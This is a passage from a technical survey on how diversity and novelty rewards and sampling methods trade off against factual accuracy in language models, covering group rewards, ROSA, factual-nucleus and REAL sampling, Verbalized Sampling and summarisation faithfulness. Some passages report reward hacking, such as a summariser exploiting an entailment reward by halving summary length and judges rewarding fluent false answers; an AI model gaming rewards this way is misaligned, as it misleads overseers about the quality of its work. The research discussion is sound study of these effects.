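Ordinary training doesn't account for this side effect, since each sample's advantage depends on its own reward. But some methods give the whole group one score, such as average correctness multiplied by the number of distinct answers per sample. The group with uranium would score 7/8 × 3/8, or 0.33, while a group with a sixth radium answer instead would score 1 × 2/8, or 0.25. A false answer can therefore raise the group's reward even when the checker is perfect.

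### When the quality score misses the error

So far the reward has scored uranium as false, but a judge model or a model of human preferences might not. If it gives the true answers a quality score of 1 and uranium 0.9, perhaps because the answer is fluent and on topic, the multiplied rewards are 0.9 for uranium, 0.857 for polonium and 0.429 for radium. Uranium then has the largest advantage in the group, at +0.31. Without the diversity bonus, its advantage would have been slightly negative.

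The problem can appear even when the quality score is much more accurate than this. Uranium has a positive advantage whenever its quality score is above 0.55, so training can reinforce this false answer even when the judge scores the true answers clearly higher.

A gate fails in a similar way. With a threshold of 0.8, uranium passes and gets the largest bonus. Its total reward is higher than radium's at any λ above 0.175 and higher than polonium's at any λ above 0.7. A threshold of 0.95 would exclude uranium, but no threshold helps if the false answer scores as high as the true ones.

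Multiplying or gating therefore protects accuracy only as far as the quality score detects falsehood. For the product, detection isn't always enough. Suppose the responses are full biographies and the quality score is factual precision, measured without error. A biography with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.9, and if it differs from all the others, it beats a fully supported biography whose d is 6/7, because the extra diversity outweighs the two detected errors. A gate that admits only fully supported biographies would prevent this, but it would also reject most long responses.

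*Forty Shades of Blue* rewards unusual answers that pass a loose quality test, which does not check facts. Its method, MoDA, has one model answer each prompt in six numbered roles and gives each qualifying answer a bonus for its distance from the nearest other answer. To qualify, an answer needs a high enough score from a preference model. The threshold starts at the lowest score among five responses from the original model and rises by a fraction of the gap between their average and their best. When the prompt asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the six roles named six different books, including the crime novel *The Night Fire*. A preference model can give that answer a high score without any check that the book appears in such lists.

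*Forty Shades of Blue* reports scores on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. With step-by-step thinking turned off, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 22.2% to 57.9% after training, while GLM-4-9B's fell from 44.8% to 34.5%. The test left out the role instructions that produce varied answers, so the scores don't measure how often those answers are false.

Errors may also be more likely than true answers to earn a diversity bonus, though this is an inference from how the bonus works. If five of eight answers give Curie's birth year as 1867 and the other three give three different wrong years, each wrong answer has a d of 1 and each right one has a d of 3/7. The semantic entropy results of Farquhar and colleagues also support this inference. The exception is a widespread misconception, where the five matching answers are false and the bonus favours the rarer answers,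 which may be true.

The KL penalty also does not reliably protect against a flawed quality score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* studies rewards with heavy-tailed errors, where extremely large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. It proves that some policies can then get arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original model. Scores limited to the range from 0 to 1 can't have errors that large, so the result applies mainly to preference models with no upper limit on their scores.

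### Diversity from uncertainty about the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues propose doing without a diversity bonus. They argue that a single fixed reward function always has an optimal policy that gives just one answer. In their view, variety makes sense when the right reward function is uncertain, for example because a request leaves the user's preferences open or a judge may be unreliable.

Their method, ROSA, draws n answers from the model and a reward function from a distribution over the possible ones. It scores the set by its best answer under that function:

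objective = average of max(R(y₁), …, R(yₙ)) over reward functions R and sets of n answers

Repeating an answer can't raise the maximum, so a model does better by covering other possibilities. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and one rewards only radium while the other rewards only polonium. The optimal policy names each element half of the time, whether n is 2 or 200. Uranium gets a probability of zero because neither function rewards it, and there is no reward for being different in itself. GX-Chen and colleagues prove this for any number of equally likely reward functions, provided each rewards exactly one answer and no two reward the same one.

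One experiment trained a model on mathematics problems with four reward functions. All four required a correct solution, but each favored a different length, so the uncertainty was only about style. The trained model produced solutions of all four lengths and was as accurate as a model trained in the ordinary way.

Uncertainty about the truth has a very different effect. Suppose the reward functions represent three possible birth years for someone, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimal share of each answer when the probabilities are unequal. With n = 2, the model should give the three years 67%, 33% and 0% of the time. With n = 8, the shares are 41%, 35% and 24%.

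If the probabilities are accurate, about 38% of the model's answers at n = 8 would be right, compared with 60% if it always gave the most likely year. The chance that at least one of eight answers is right would rise from 60% to 97%. This would help someone who can check all eight answers but hurt someone who reads only one.

ROSA also depends on the distribution of reward functions it is given. In another experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on mathematics problems with eight judges, of which six, three or one had the correct answer, without telling the model which ones. ROSA coped with the bad judges better than ordinary training did, and better than two cautious methods that penalise disagreement between judges. It also had a higher pass@k on problems from a later competition, although pass@k gives full credit for one right answer among k. ROSA relied on the judges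 disagreeing. If all eight had made the same mistake, the distribution would have contained no uncertainty, and ROSA would have trained the model to repeat the error.

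## Experiments that change only how text is sampled

A reward formula shows which answers training would favour, but not how many of a model's unusual answers are false. The simplest way to find out is to change only how the model picks tokens. Training can change both what a model knows and how it writes, so a change in accuracy after training has several possible causes. If the weights stay fixed, so does the model's knowledge, and any change in accuracy must come from the choice of tokens. Some of the methods below also change the prompt or add a source text, but the main comparisons all use models without further training.

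### Early measurements

The first large study of this kind, *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021), measured how often the word sequences in a model's text also appeared in its training data. It did not measure whether the text was true. For models trained on Wikipedia, 2–3% of two-word sequences were new, compared with 6% in human-written articles. Sequences of more than six words were new more often in the models' text than in the human text, although GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of over 1,000 words.

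Raising the temperature, the p of top-p sampling, or the k of top-k sampling (which keeps only the k most likely tokens) made the text more novel. Every change that increased novelty also lowered quality as measured by perplexity, which is high when a second language model gives the text a low probability. Low probability does not indicate that text is false, so this result is little evidence about accuracy. With p = 0.95, GPT-2 came close to human-written web text on both novelty and perplexity (93.7 against 89.4), so some of the measured loss of quality may only be a return to the normal range of human writing.

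In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) had models continue 16,000 opening sentences, half true and half false, and checked the continuations against Wikipedia. They measured *entity error*, the share of names, places, dates and similar items that don't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article, and used a classifier to estimate how many continuations follow from a Wikipedia sentence. They measured diversity as the share of four-word sequences that were distinct across ten continuations of the same prompt.

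When given true prompts, a model with 1.3 billion parameters had an entity error of 39.9% with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and 52.4% with top-p sampling at p = 0.9. A model with 530 billion parameters had errors of 20.9% and 33.3%. Random sampling raised the error by about 12.5 percentage points at both sizes, and raised diversity from below 0.1 to about 0.9. The larger model still made fewer errors with random sampling than the smaller one did with greedy decoding, so the difference in knowledge mattered more than the difference in sampling.

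These models are long out of date, and the measure probably overstates how much variety reduces accuracy. It counts a true statement as an error if the names in it are missing from one particular article, so a continuation is penalised for moving to a related subject. Greedy decoding also has an unfair advantage. About a third of the smaller model's greedy continuations ended in a repeating loop, and a text that repeats one sentence has few chances to introduce a wrong name. The automatic scores correlated well with fact-checks by one of the paper's authors (about 0.8), but less well with a majority vote that included two crowd workers (about 0.47).

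### Less randomness later in the sentence

Lee and colleagues suspected that randomness does most of its damage late in a sentence. One of their models wrote "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister", which it had made up. The first four words commit the model to nothing false, but after them only a few continuations are true. Their method, *factual-nucleus sampling*, therefore lowers p as each sentence goes on. For the token in position t of a sentence, it uses

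p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

Here λ is a decay factor and ω is the floor for p. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the procedure draws the first token from the top 90% of the probability, the second from the top 81%, the fifth from the top 59% and the tenth from the top 35%. From the twelfth token on, p stays at its floor of 0.3. After a full stop, t resets to 1 and p to 0.9.

The reset and the floor are there because decay alone makes p so small that the procedure behaves like greedy decoding. With decay alone, 31% of continuations ended in repetition. The reset cut this to 10% and the floor to 7%. These are the results for the 1.3-billion-parameter model after true prompts:

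| Decoding | Entity error | Supported by a Wikipedia sentence | Diversity | Ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Factual-nucleus, floor 0.3 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Factual-nucleus, floor 0.7 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |

With the floor at 0.3, Lee and colleagues report eleven times the diversity of greedy decoding at similar factuality. This increase is less impressive than it sounds, because greedy decoding gives the same continuation every time. Ten identical continuations can't score above 0.1 for diversity, and almost any randomness will multiply that score. Calling the factuality "similar" is also a little generous, since the share of supported continuations fell by about a fifth.

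A fairer comparison is with ordinary top-p sampling at a lower p. Lee and colleagues tried values of p from 0.3 to 0.9, and factual-nucleus sampling had a lower entity error at the same level of diversity throughout. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on where in the sentence the randomness falls as well as how much there is.

### Estimating which choices are risky

A word's position in a sentence is only a rough guide to the risk of a factual error. A model's probabilities may be spread out because it doesn't know who wrote a film, or because the next sentence could reasonably begin in many ways. A low p would help in the first case and only remove good options in the second, but the two distributions can look alike. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses model size to tell the two cases apart.

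Their method relies on entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens. On a question of fact, entropy tends to fall as models get larger and know more. Where there are many good continuations, it stays high at every size. Chang and colleagues fit a curve to the entropies of models from one family and extend it to an imaginary model of infinite size. The difference between the real model's entropy and that limit, d, estimates how much of the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. The cutoff for top-p sampling is then

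p = exp(−d/T)

where T is a setting that trades accuracy against diversity. Suppose T = 2 and the model's entropy is 3 in both cases. If the limit for the screenwriter's name is 1, then d = 2 and p is about 0.37. If the limit for the sentence opening is 2.9, then d = 0.1 and p is about 0.95. A small model with 70 million parameters predicts the curve from the text so far, so nobody has to run the whole family of models for every token.

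The paper proves that if these estimates are exact and some ideal cutoff g separates true tokens from false ones, the method's cutoff is at most g^(1/T). At T = 1, the cutoff would be at most g, which would exclude every false token. The human evaluation used T = 2, where the method's cutoff could be as high as 0.71 if the ideal cutoff were 0.5, so the theorem no longer guarantees that false tokens are excluded.

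On Lee and colleagues' prompts, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters was more factual with REAL sampling than with top-p sampling at every level of diversity. The human evidence is weaker. Crowd workers compared continuations of 100 prompts at settings with similar diversity, and rated REAL sampling more factual than top-p in 26% of comparisons and less factual in 20.5%, not a significant difference. The difference from top-p became significant (35.5% against 21.5%) when Chang and colleagues combined REAL sampling with contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that a large model scores higher than a small one does. But compared with contrastive decoding alone, the combination was rated more factual in 23.5% of comparisons and less factual in 23%. Most of the improvement that people noticed therefore seems to come from contrastive decoding.

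Chang and colleagues also point out that some diversity *is* hallucination, so a method that removes false answers loses diversity on paper.

A chatbot with a source text can fall back on it when it is unsure. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, study chatbots that receive a relevant sentence of knowledge with each conversation. Copying that sentence is faithful but dull, while random sampling introduces errors. Their method, DoGe, computes the next token's probabilities twice, with and without the knowledge sentence, and scores the model's confidence as

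√(highest probability / (entropy + 1))

The confidence score is 0.77 when the most likely next token has a probability of 0.9 and the entropy is 0.5, and 0.20 when the probability is 0.2 and the entropy is 4. If the model is confident enough without the knowledge sentence, or if the sentence makes it less confident, DoGe hides the sentence and uses top-p sampling. Otherwise, it shows the sentence and picks from the four most likely tokens, favouring those that fit the sentence and don't repeat earlier text.

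Yang and colleagues tested it with Llama-2-7B-chat on conversations about Wikipedia topics:

| Decoding | Different word pairs | Faithful to the source | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 40.3% | 31.5% | 87.0% |
| Top-p | 44.6% | 25.3% | 81.5% |
| Factual-nucleus | 43.1% | 26.4% | 84.0% |
| DoGe | 49.6% | 43.9% | 87.5% |

GPT-4 judged only 200 responses for the factual column, so DoGe's lead over greedy decoding is a single response. The result is better read as more varied wording with no measured loss of accuracy. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers supplied knowledge sentences that people had already selected as relevant. Yang and colleagues warn that DoGe is likely to spread misinformation if the source is wrong.

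The first column mostly reflects how much wording varies across different conversations, rather than across several answers to one prompt, since greedy decoding gives the same answer to a prompt every time and still scores 40%. The other two columns show that faithfulness and factuality can differ widely. Fewer than half of DoGe's responses were faithful to the knowledge sentence but nearly nine in ten were factual, which is possible because a response can add true information that the source doesn't contain.

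### Whether reducing hallucination reduces variety

If variety and accuracy really pull against each other, methods that reduce hallucination should make output less varied. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected this and tested three such methods:

- In chain of verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft.
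- DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers, subtracts the token scores of an earlier layer of the network from those of a later one, which favours tokens that gain support on the way through.
- Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt.

Of the methods tested, only DoLa is purely a change in how the model picks tokens. The tasks were programming problems and stories, with models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. For programs, "divergent creativity" was the share of techniques in a solution that didn't appear in about thirty human solutions, a kind of novelty. An unusual technique raises this score even if the program doesn't work. For stories, the score was based on the share of different word sequences, and neither score measures factual accuracy.

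Chain of verification raised the scores of most models. The gain reached 12.5% for the smallest Llama model on programming and was about 5–8% for two Llama models on stories, while a Mistral model's scores changed by −3% to +2% on programming. DoLa usually lowered the scores, by up to 2.5% on programming and by 2–8% on stories. Retrieval, which Banerjee and colleagues tried only on programming, changed the scores by a few percent in either direction. It drew on coding tutorials that often didn't match the problems, which may have limited its effect.

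These results count against a general rule that reducing hallucination makes output less varied. But the baseline was a single draft, so chain of verification may owe its gain to revision of any kind. The creativity tasks also didn't require facts, so they can't show whether accuracy and variety rose together in the same text. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that DoLa suppresses early layers that matter for creativity, but in Yang and colleagues' dialogue test it had almost no effect on diversity or factual accuracy. DoLa produced the same share of different word pairs as greedy decoding and had a factual score of 86.5%, compared with 87.0% for greedy decoding.

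### What a cutoff can't fix

Most of the sampling methods so far rank tokens by probability and discard those below a cutoff. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, asked how well any such method could do. They studied 14 models and found two separate problems.

A token's rank can be a poor guide to the quality of the story that follows. In one experiment, researchers forced a model to continue a story with particular tokens, let it finish with greedy decoding, and had a judge model score the result. After the opening word "In", the token ranked 35,007th ("Darth") led to a story with a perfect score, while the token ranked 208th ("eeded") led to "Ineeded to write a story, so I did." Any rank cutoff that removes "eeded" also removes "Darth".

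The loss compounds as the text gets longer. If excluding errors also discards a fifth of the good continuations at each of ten steps, only about 11% (0.8¹⁰) of the good sequences can still be generated. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues restricted the first two steps to tokens that the judge had approved, diversity measured by embedding distance was 0.40. The best ordinary cutoff that kept at least 80% of output valid reached 0.33.

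The other problem is that the distribution is too steep at the top and has a long tail. Suppose a question has four correct answers, the model ranks all four above every wrong one, and each answer is 0.316 times as likely as the one before. The correct answers then have 99% of the probability, but the first has 68% and the fourth only 2%, so together they are about as varied as 2.4 equally likely answers. Tripling the temperature raises the 2.4 to 3.7, but it also raises the share of wrong answers from 1% to 22%.

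Banayeeanzade and colleagues also asked models to name a random US state, the test in their paper closest to a factual question. Raising the temperature on its own moved a lot of probability to invalid answers before the states became equally likely. When the cutoff at each step was set to the number of valid tokens, without specifying which tokens were valid, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could name all the states evenly with no errors. The model already ranked every valid token above every invalid one, so the errors at high temperature came from the sampling rather than a lack of knowledge.

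For stories and jokes, "valid" mainly means grammatical, sensible and relevant. The judge agreed with human labels on about 81% of 100 test texts. The results support the claim that cutoffs discard good options, but they don't measure how many false statements a higher temperature adds.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, change the prompt instead of the cutoff. They ask the model for, say, five answers in one response, each with an estimated probability. They argue that asking for one joke gets the most typical joke, while asking for a distribution of jokes gets something closer to the range in the model's training data.

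They blame part of the sameness on human raters. In 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to prefer the response to which an untuned model gave a higher probability. If a reward includes this preference with weight α, training raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. With α = β, radium in the Curie example would go from 2.5 times as likely as polonium to 6.25 times as likely, although both answers are correct.

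One experiment on Verbalized Sampling measured the variety and correctness of the same answers. It used 40 questions such as "Name a US state", each with at least 20 correct answers, and collected 100 answers per question. When the models gave one answer at a time, they covered 10% of the correct answers and made almost no errors. With Verbalized Sampling they covered 67%, or 71% in a version spread over several turns, and 96% of the answers were correct. For most purposes, covering nearly seven times as many correct answers is worth an error rate of about 4%.

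Most of the gain came from asking for more than one answer. A plain request for a list, without probabilities, reached 64% coverage with the same 96% accuracy. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that Verbalized Sampling had little advantage over a plain request for all the answers. With GPT-4o and 100 answers, the plain request reached 93% coverage, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt reached 78%.

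Zhang and colleagues also claim that the method doesn't reduce factual accuracy. That claim rests on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions with one correct answer each. Each method produced five answers per question:

| Method | Top answer correct | At least one of five correct |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 31.0% | 43.0% |
| Plain list | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 32.9% | 44.8% |
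| Step-by-step reasoning, one answer at a time | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning with Verbalized Sampling | 34.8% | 48.5% |

These averages show that the model's first choice gets no worse. But neither column counts the false answers among the five, so the test doesn't show that the varied answers are accurate. If a question has one correct answer and the model gives five different ones, at least four are wrong, even if the top answer is right. Someone who reads only the top answer loses no accuracy but doesn't benefit from the variety, and someone who picks from the list at random could see many more errors than before.

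### What carries over to training

The effect of sampling applies most directly to a reward that favors unusual answers regardless of whether they are correct. A bonus of −γ × ln π_ref(y), which is largest for the answers least likely under the original model, raises each starting probability to the power 1 − γ/β. If the rest of the reward is the same for true and false answers, then the best policy for a one-token answer is exactly the original model at a temperature of 1/(1 − γ/β), which is 2 when β = 0.5 and γ = 0.25. Such a reward should reduce accuracy for the same reason that a higher temperature does.

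Training can also do better than any cutoff, because it can change the ranking. Lee and colleagues continued training their 1.3-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, putting the article's title before each sentence and computing the loss only on the sentence's second half. With top-p sampling at 0.9 before and after, entity error fell from 52.4% to 31.6%, while diversity fell only from 0.88 to 0.81. The new entity error was lower than the original model's with greedy decoding, although fewer continuations were supported by a Wikipedia sentence (7.6% against 12.9%). Training on the same articles in the ordinary way barely changed the error. This training used no reward, but it shows that a trained model can improve on the trade-off measured with fixed weights. The US state test also suggests this, since a reward that recognised valid answers could in principle even out their probabilities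 without raising those of invalid ones.

Training with a diversity bonus can also reduce accuracy more than a change in sampling can. Top-p sampling never picks a token outside its cutoff. But if false answers earn the bonus, training can turn one that the cutoff used to exclude into the most likely answer, which the same cutoff then includes. Decoding experiments therefore can't set an upper limit on the errors that a badly designed reward can cause.

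These experiments show how to compare a trained model fairly with its baseline. Switching from greedy decoding to top-p sampling changed entity error by more than twelve points without any training, so if a study samples the two models differently, the reward may appear to cause a difference that came from sampling. Even identical settings can mislead if training has made the model's output distribution more peaked. Chang and colleagues avoid this problem by running each method at many settings and comparing accuracy at equal diversity, and the same check would work for a trained model.

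## Training summarisers to use new wording

By 2018, researchers were already training models to summarise news articles with a reward for novelty. Summaries suit this kind of test because researchers can measure both novelty and accuracy against the source article. A program can count the word sequences in a summary that don't appear in the article, and a reader can check every claim against it. However, this check measures only whether the summary is faithful to the article, not whether its claims are true.

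Researchers in this field call novelty relative to the source *abstractiveness*, and call a summary that mostly copies *extractive*.

### A reward for phrases that aren't in the article

The summarisers of the time mostly copied. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, about 6% of the three-word sequences in one leading system's summaries were new, compared with 70% in summaries written by people. Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, tried to narrow this gap with a novelty reward:

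N = (different three-word sequences in the summary that are not in the article) / (different three-word sequences in the summary)

novelty reward = N × (words in the summary) / (words in the reference summary)

total reward = 0.9 × ROUGE-L + 0.1 × novelty reward

The reference summary is a human-written summary of the same article. ROUGE-L measures how much the model's summary overlaps with it, using the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. The length ratio stops the model from earning a high novelty reward with a very short summary.

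Suppose the whole article is "Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911", and the reference summary is "Curie received a Nobel Prize in 1911". A model could write either of these:

- Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 (faithful)
- Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911 (unfaithful)

Each summary has eight three-word sequences, and the one changed word makes three of them new, so N is 3/8 for both. Each summary has ten words and the reference has seven, so the summary with a harmless synonym and the one with a made-up prize both get a novelty reward of 0.54.

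ROUGE-L doesn't fix this. The unfaithful summary shares six words with the reference in the same order, while the faithful one shares five because it replaced "received" with "won". Their ROUGE-L scores are 0.71 and 0.59, so the total reward is 0.69 for the unfaithful summary and 0.58 for the faithful one. If the reference had used "won", the faithful summary would have scored higher. The reward doesn't measure whether the summary's claims match the article.

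Another problem is that, because of the length ratio, adding a clause in new words raises the novelty reward whether or not the article supports the clause. A text has almost as many three-word sequences as words, so the reward is roughly the number of new sequences divided by the length of the reference summary.

Adding the reward to the final version of the model raised the share of new three-word sequences in its summaries from 19.8% to 37.3%, while ROUGE-L stayed at about 38. Five people rated 100 summaries for readability and relevance. Relevance was similar to that of two earlier systems, and readability was slightly lower (6.4 out of 10, against 6.8). Kryściński and colleagues did not measure faithfulness. They showed that novelty is easy to fake. Inserting occasional random words into another model's summaries raised the share of new sequences from 25.4% to 26.5%.

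DQO, a later method whose training tasks also included news summaries, rewards diversity instead of novelty.

Novelty can also rise without a reward for it. *RewardsOfSum* (Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2021) trained the PEGASUS summariser with ROUGE-L as the only reward, alongside ordinary training on the reference summaries. One of its methods compares two or three candidate summaries of each article and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Another trains on a randomly drawn summary only when it scores higher than the model's most likely one. On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, training on varied candidates raised the share of new three-word sequences by up to 13.8 percentage points. ROUGE-L rose by about 0.3 points, and again nobody measured faithfulness.

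### How faithfulness changes as novelty rises

In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) asked people to check summary sentences from several systems against the source articles, excluding sentences copied whole. Some systems were trained on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, and others on XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary and the model sees only the rest.

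After training on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, a pointer-generator network wrote summaries in which 13% of the three-word sequences were new, and its sentences had a faithfulness score of 70%. After training on XSum, 97% of the sequences were new and the faithfulness score was 40%. Durmus and colleagues concluded that systems face a trade-off between abstractiveness and faithfulness.

But the trade-off varies between systems. BERTSUM, which starts from a pretrained language model, scored 95% for faithfulness on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, and 39% of the sequences in its summaries were new, so it was more novel and more faithful than the pointer-generator network.

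The comparison between the two collections also makes new wording look worse for accuracy than it is. XSum's reference summaries are the opening sentences of BBC articles, which often contain details that the rest of the article never repeats. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) notes that almost 77% of these summaries contain hallucinations. Training on them teaches a model to add unsupported details as well as to paraphrase.

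Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, avoided this problem by varying novelty within a single trained model. During decoding, they multiplied a summary's probability by a penalty for each fragment copied from the article:

penalty = 2^(−L²/h²)

Here L is the number of words in the fragment, and a smaller h discourages copying more. With h = 2, copying two words in a row halves the probability, and copying four in a row divides it by 16. Inverting the factor rewards copying instead. Crowd workers checked 600 summaries at each of 17 settings, judging one randomly chosen sentence from each. These are some of the results for BART, a pretrained model that the researchers used with both collections:

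| Training data | Decoding | Novelty | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* | Copying rewarded | 9.7% | 94.8% |
| CNN and *Daily Mail* | Unchanged | 17.6% | 91.2% |
| CNN and *Daily Mail* | Copying penalised, h = 4 | 43.5% | 87.0% |
| CNN and *Daily Mail* | Copying penalised, h = 2 | 70.8% | 76.7% |
| XSum | Copying strongly rewarded | 55.8% | 53.7% |
| XSum | Unchanged | 80.8% | 45.3% |
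| XSum | Copying penalised, h = 2 | 88.3% | 40.7% |

Novelty here is 100% minus an average of several measures of a summary's overlap with its source article. In both models, faithfulness fell as novelty rose. One source article reported that a panda cub had made its debut on a Wednesday. The most novel of three summaries wrongly stated that the cub was born on Wednesday, while the other two were correct.

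These results also show a weakness in the 2018 reward. For the CNN and *Daily Mail* model, ROUGE-L was 41.0 with unchanged decoding, 41.5 with h = 4 and 39.3 with h = 2. ROUGE-L changed little while the share of unfaithful sentences rose from 9% to 23%, so it does very little to counter a novelty bonus that encourages errors.

### Comparing systems at equal novelty

Copying raises faithfulness by itself, because a sentence taken from the article is almost always faithful to it. A new method may therefore seem to improve a model's paraphrasing when it only makes the model copy more. To separate the two effects, Ladhak and colleagues measured how faithful an ordinary model would be at each level of copying.

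They sorted the training examples into four groups by how much of each reference summary's wording came from the article, then trained one model on each group. None of the four had any special training for faithfulness. On Gigaword, a collection of news headlines, the share of words taken from the source ranged from 50% for the most novel model to 87% for the least novel. Human ratings of faithfulness rose with it, from 72% to 89%. Drawing straight lines between the four results gives the expected faithfulness in the last column:

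| System | Words from the source | Faithful | Expected at that level of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss truncation drops training examples to which the model assigns very low probability, and DAE trains only on the parts of a summary that an error detector does not flag. Each raised faithfulness by three or four points over ordinary training, but neither was more faithful than a model that copied as much from the source. On a second collection, of how-to articles, DAE was more faithful than its level of copying would predict.

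Ladhak and colleagues' own method, the selector, takes the summaries from all four models, discards those that a classifier rates as unfaithful, and picks the most novel of the rest. It applies the logic of a gated bonus to choosing among finished summaries instead of to training. The selector beat ordinary training on both novelty and faithfulness, although its classifier had to be trained on human labels.

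When human judgements replaced the classifier, 98% of the selected summaries were faithful, and 64% of their words came from the source. For almost every headline, at least one of the four models had written a faithful version, and it was often fairly novel. The trade-off therefore reflects how often models make mistakes when they paraphrase, and a summary can be both novel and faithful.

Dreyer and colleagues similarly drew a trend line for each model and compared faithfulness at 50% novelty. Faithfulness was 84.4% for the model trained on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles and 56.7% for the XSum model. Much of the difference between the two therefore comes from something other than how much they paraphrase.

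Dreyer and colleagues also trained two models on the same collection of news stories, cutting the input after 800 words for one and 500 for the other. At equal novelty, the model with more input was more faithful (68.9% against 64.4%). They attribute this to the shorter input omitting more of the facts in the reference summaries, so that the model learns to make things up.

### Raising faithfulness without just copying

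In *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization*, Zhu, Hinthorn and colleagues (2020) changed the model's design instead of the reward. Their summariser, FASum, extracts facts from the article as triples of subject, relation and object, links them in a graph, and uses the graph to write the summary. On CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, it scored 87.8 on an automatic consistency check, compared with 85.0 for the same model without the graph. Human raters also found it more consistent.

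Zhu and colleagues present FASum as both highly abstractive and consistent, but their evidence for the two properties comes mostly from different datasets. They measured novelty on XSum, where FASum used more new phrases than the BottomUp and UniLM systems. Its consistency score on XSum was higher than BottomUp's (81.5 against 78.0) but lower than UniLM's (83.2), and the graph added only 0.9 points to that score. FASum is therefore a counterexample to the trade-off between novelty and consistency when compared with BottomUp, but not with UniLM.

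A more direct approach is to reward faithfulness. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used a classifier that estimates the probability that one text entails another, meaning that the second follows from the first. Their reward is

(1 − α) × ln P(the article entails the summary) + α × ln(π_SL / π)

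where π_SL and π are the probabilities of the summary under the original summariser and the model in training. Averaged over the model's own summaries, the second term is a KL penalty. If α = 0.1, a summary with an entailment probability of 0.9 gets −0.09 from the first term, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets −2.07.

The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter model on XSum, using a parameter α whose higher values kept the model closer to the original. With α = 0.1, the share of human ratings that found the summary fully supported by the article rose from 27% to 57%. With α = 0.2, it rose to 39%. Ratings for covering the important points and for conciseness also rose.

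The more faithful model was somewhat less abstractive. The share of its words that weren't in the article fell from 31% to 25%, and its summaries shrank from about 22 words to 18. Some of this loss of novelty is welcome, because made-up names also count as new words. The α = 0.2 model became more faithful partly by making fewer specific claims. Roit and colleagues studied 60 summaries whose entailment verdict changed during its training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 cases the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had used a broader phrase, such as "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida".

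Extra copying doesn't seem to explain the whole gain. Among smaller models, FactPegasus took slightly more of its words from the article than the entailment-trained model did (78% against 76%) and copied in longer stretches, but 62% of its summaries passed the entailment check, compared with 80% for the entailment-trained model. The entailment-trained model also scored higher on a separate measure based on questions and answers, though by a smaller margin.

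The reward relied on a classifier that missed errors human raters caught. The classifier accepted 95% of the large model's summaries, far more than the raters did. Of 39 summaries that most raters found unsupported, 28 had small additions such as names, numbers or job titles, and most of these had passed the classifier. The smallest model exploited the reward more obviously, by shortening its summaries to half the length of the references.

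### Whether the trade-off persists in newer models

These systems are now obsolete, and newer models paraphrase without being rewarded for it. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that when gpt-oss and Llama 4 wrote very short summaries of scientific papers, about 93% of the three-word sequences in the summaries were absent from the papers' abstracts. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) found low average rates of hallucination in news summaries by language models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, and rated the models' summaries as more consistent with the articles than the reference summaries were. However, the two studies used different models and texts, so they don't show high novelty and high faithfulness in the same summaries.

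A summary can score low on consistency with its article because it adds accurate context from elsewhere. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) checked claims against outside sources and found that human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than model summaries. It attributes this to people more often adding outside information deliberately as context, while models more often make it up. Checking only against the article therefore penalises human writers more, and a reward based on that check would discourage true context.

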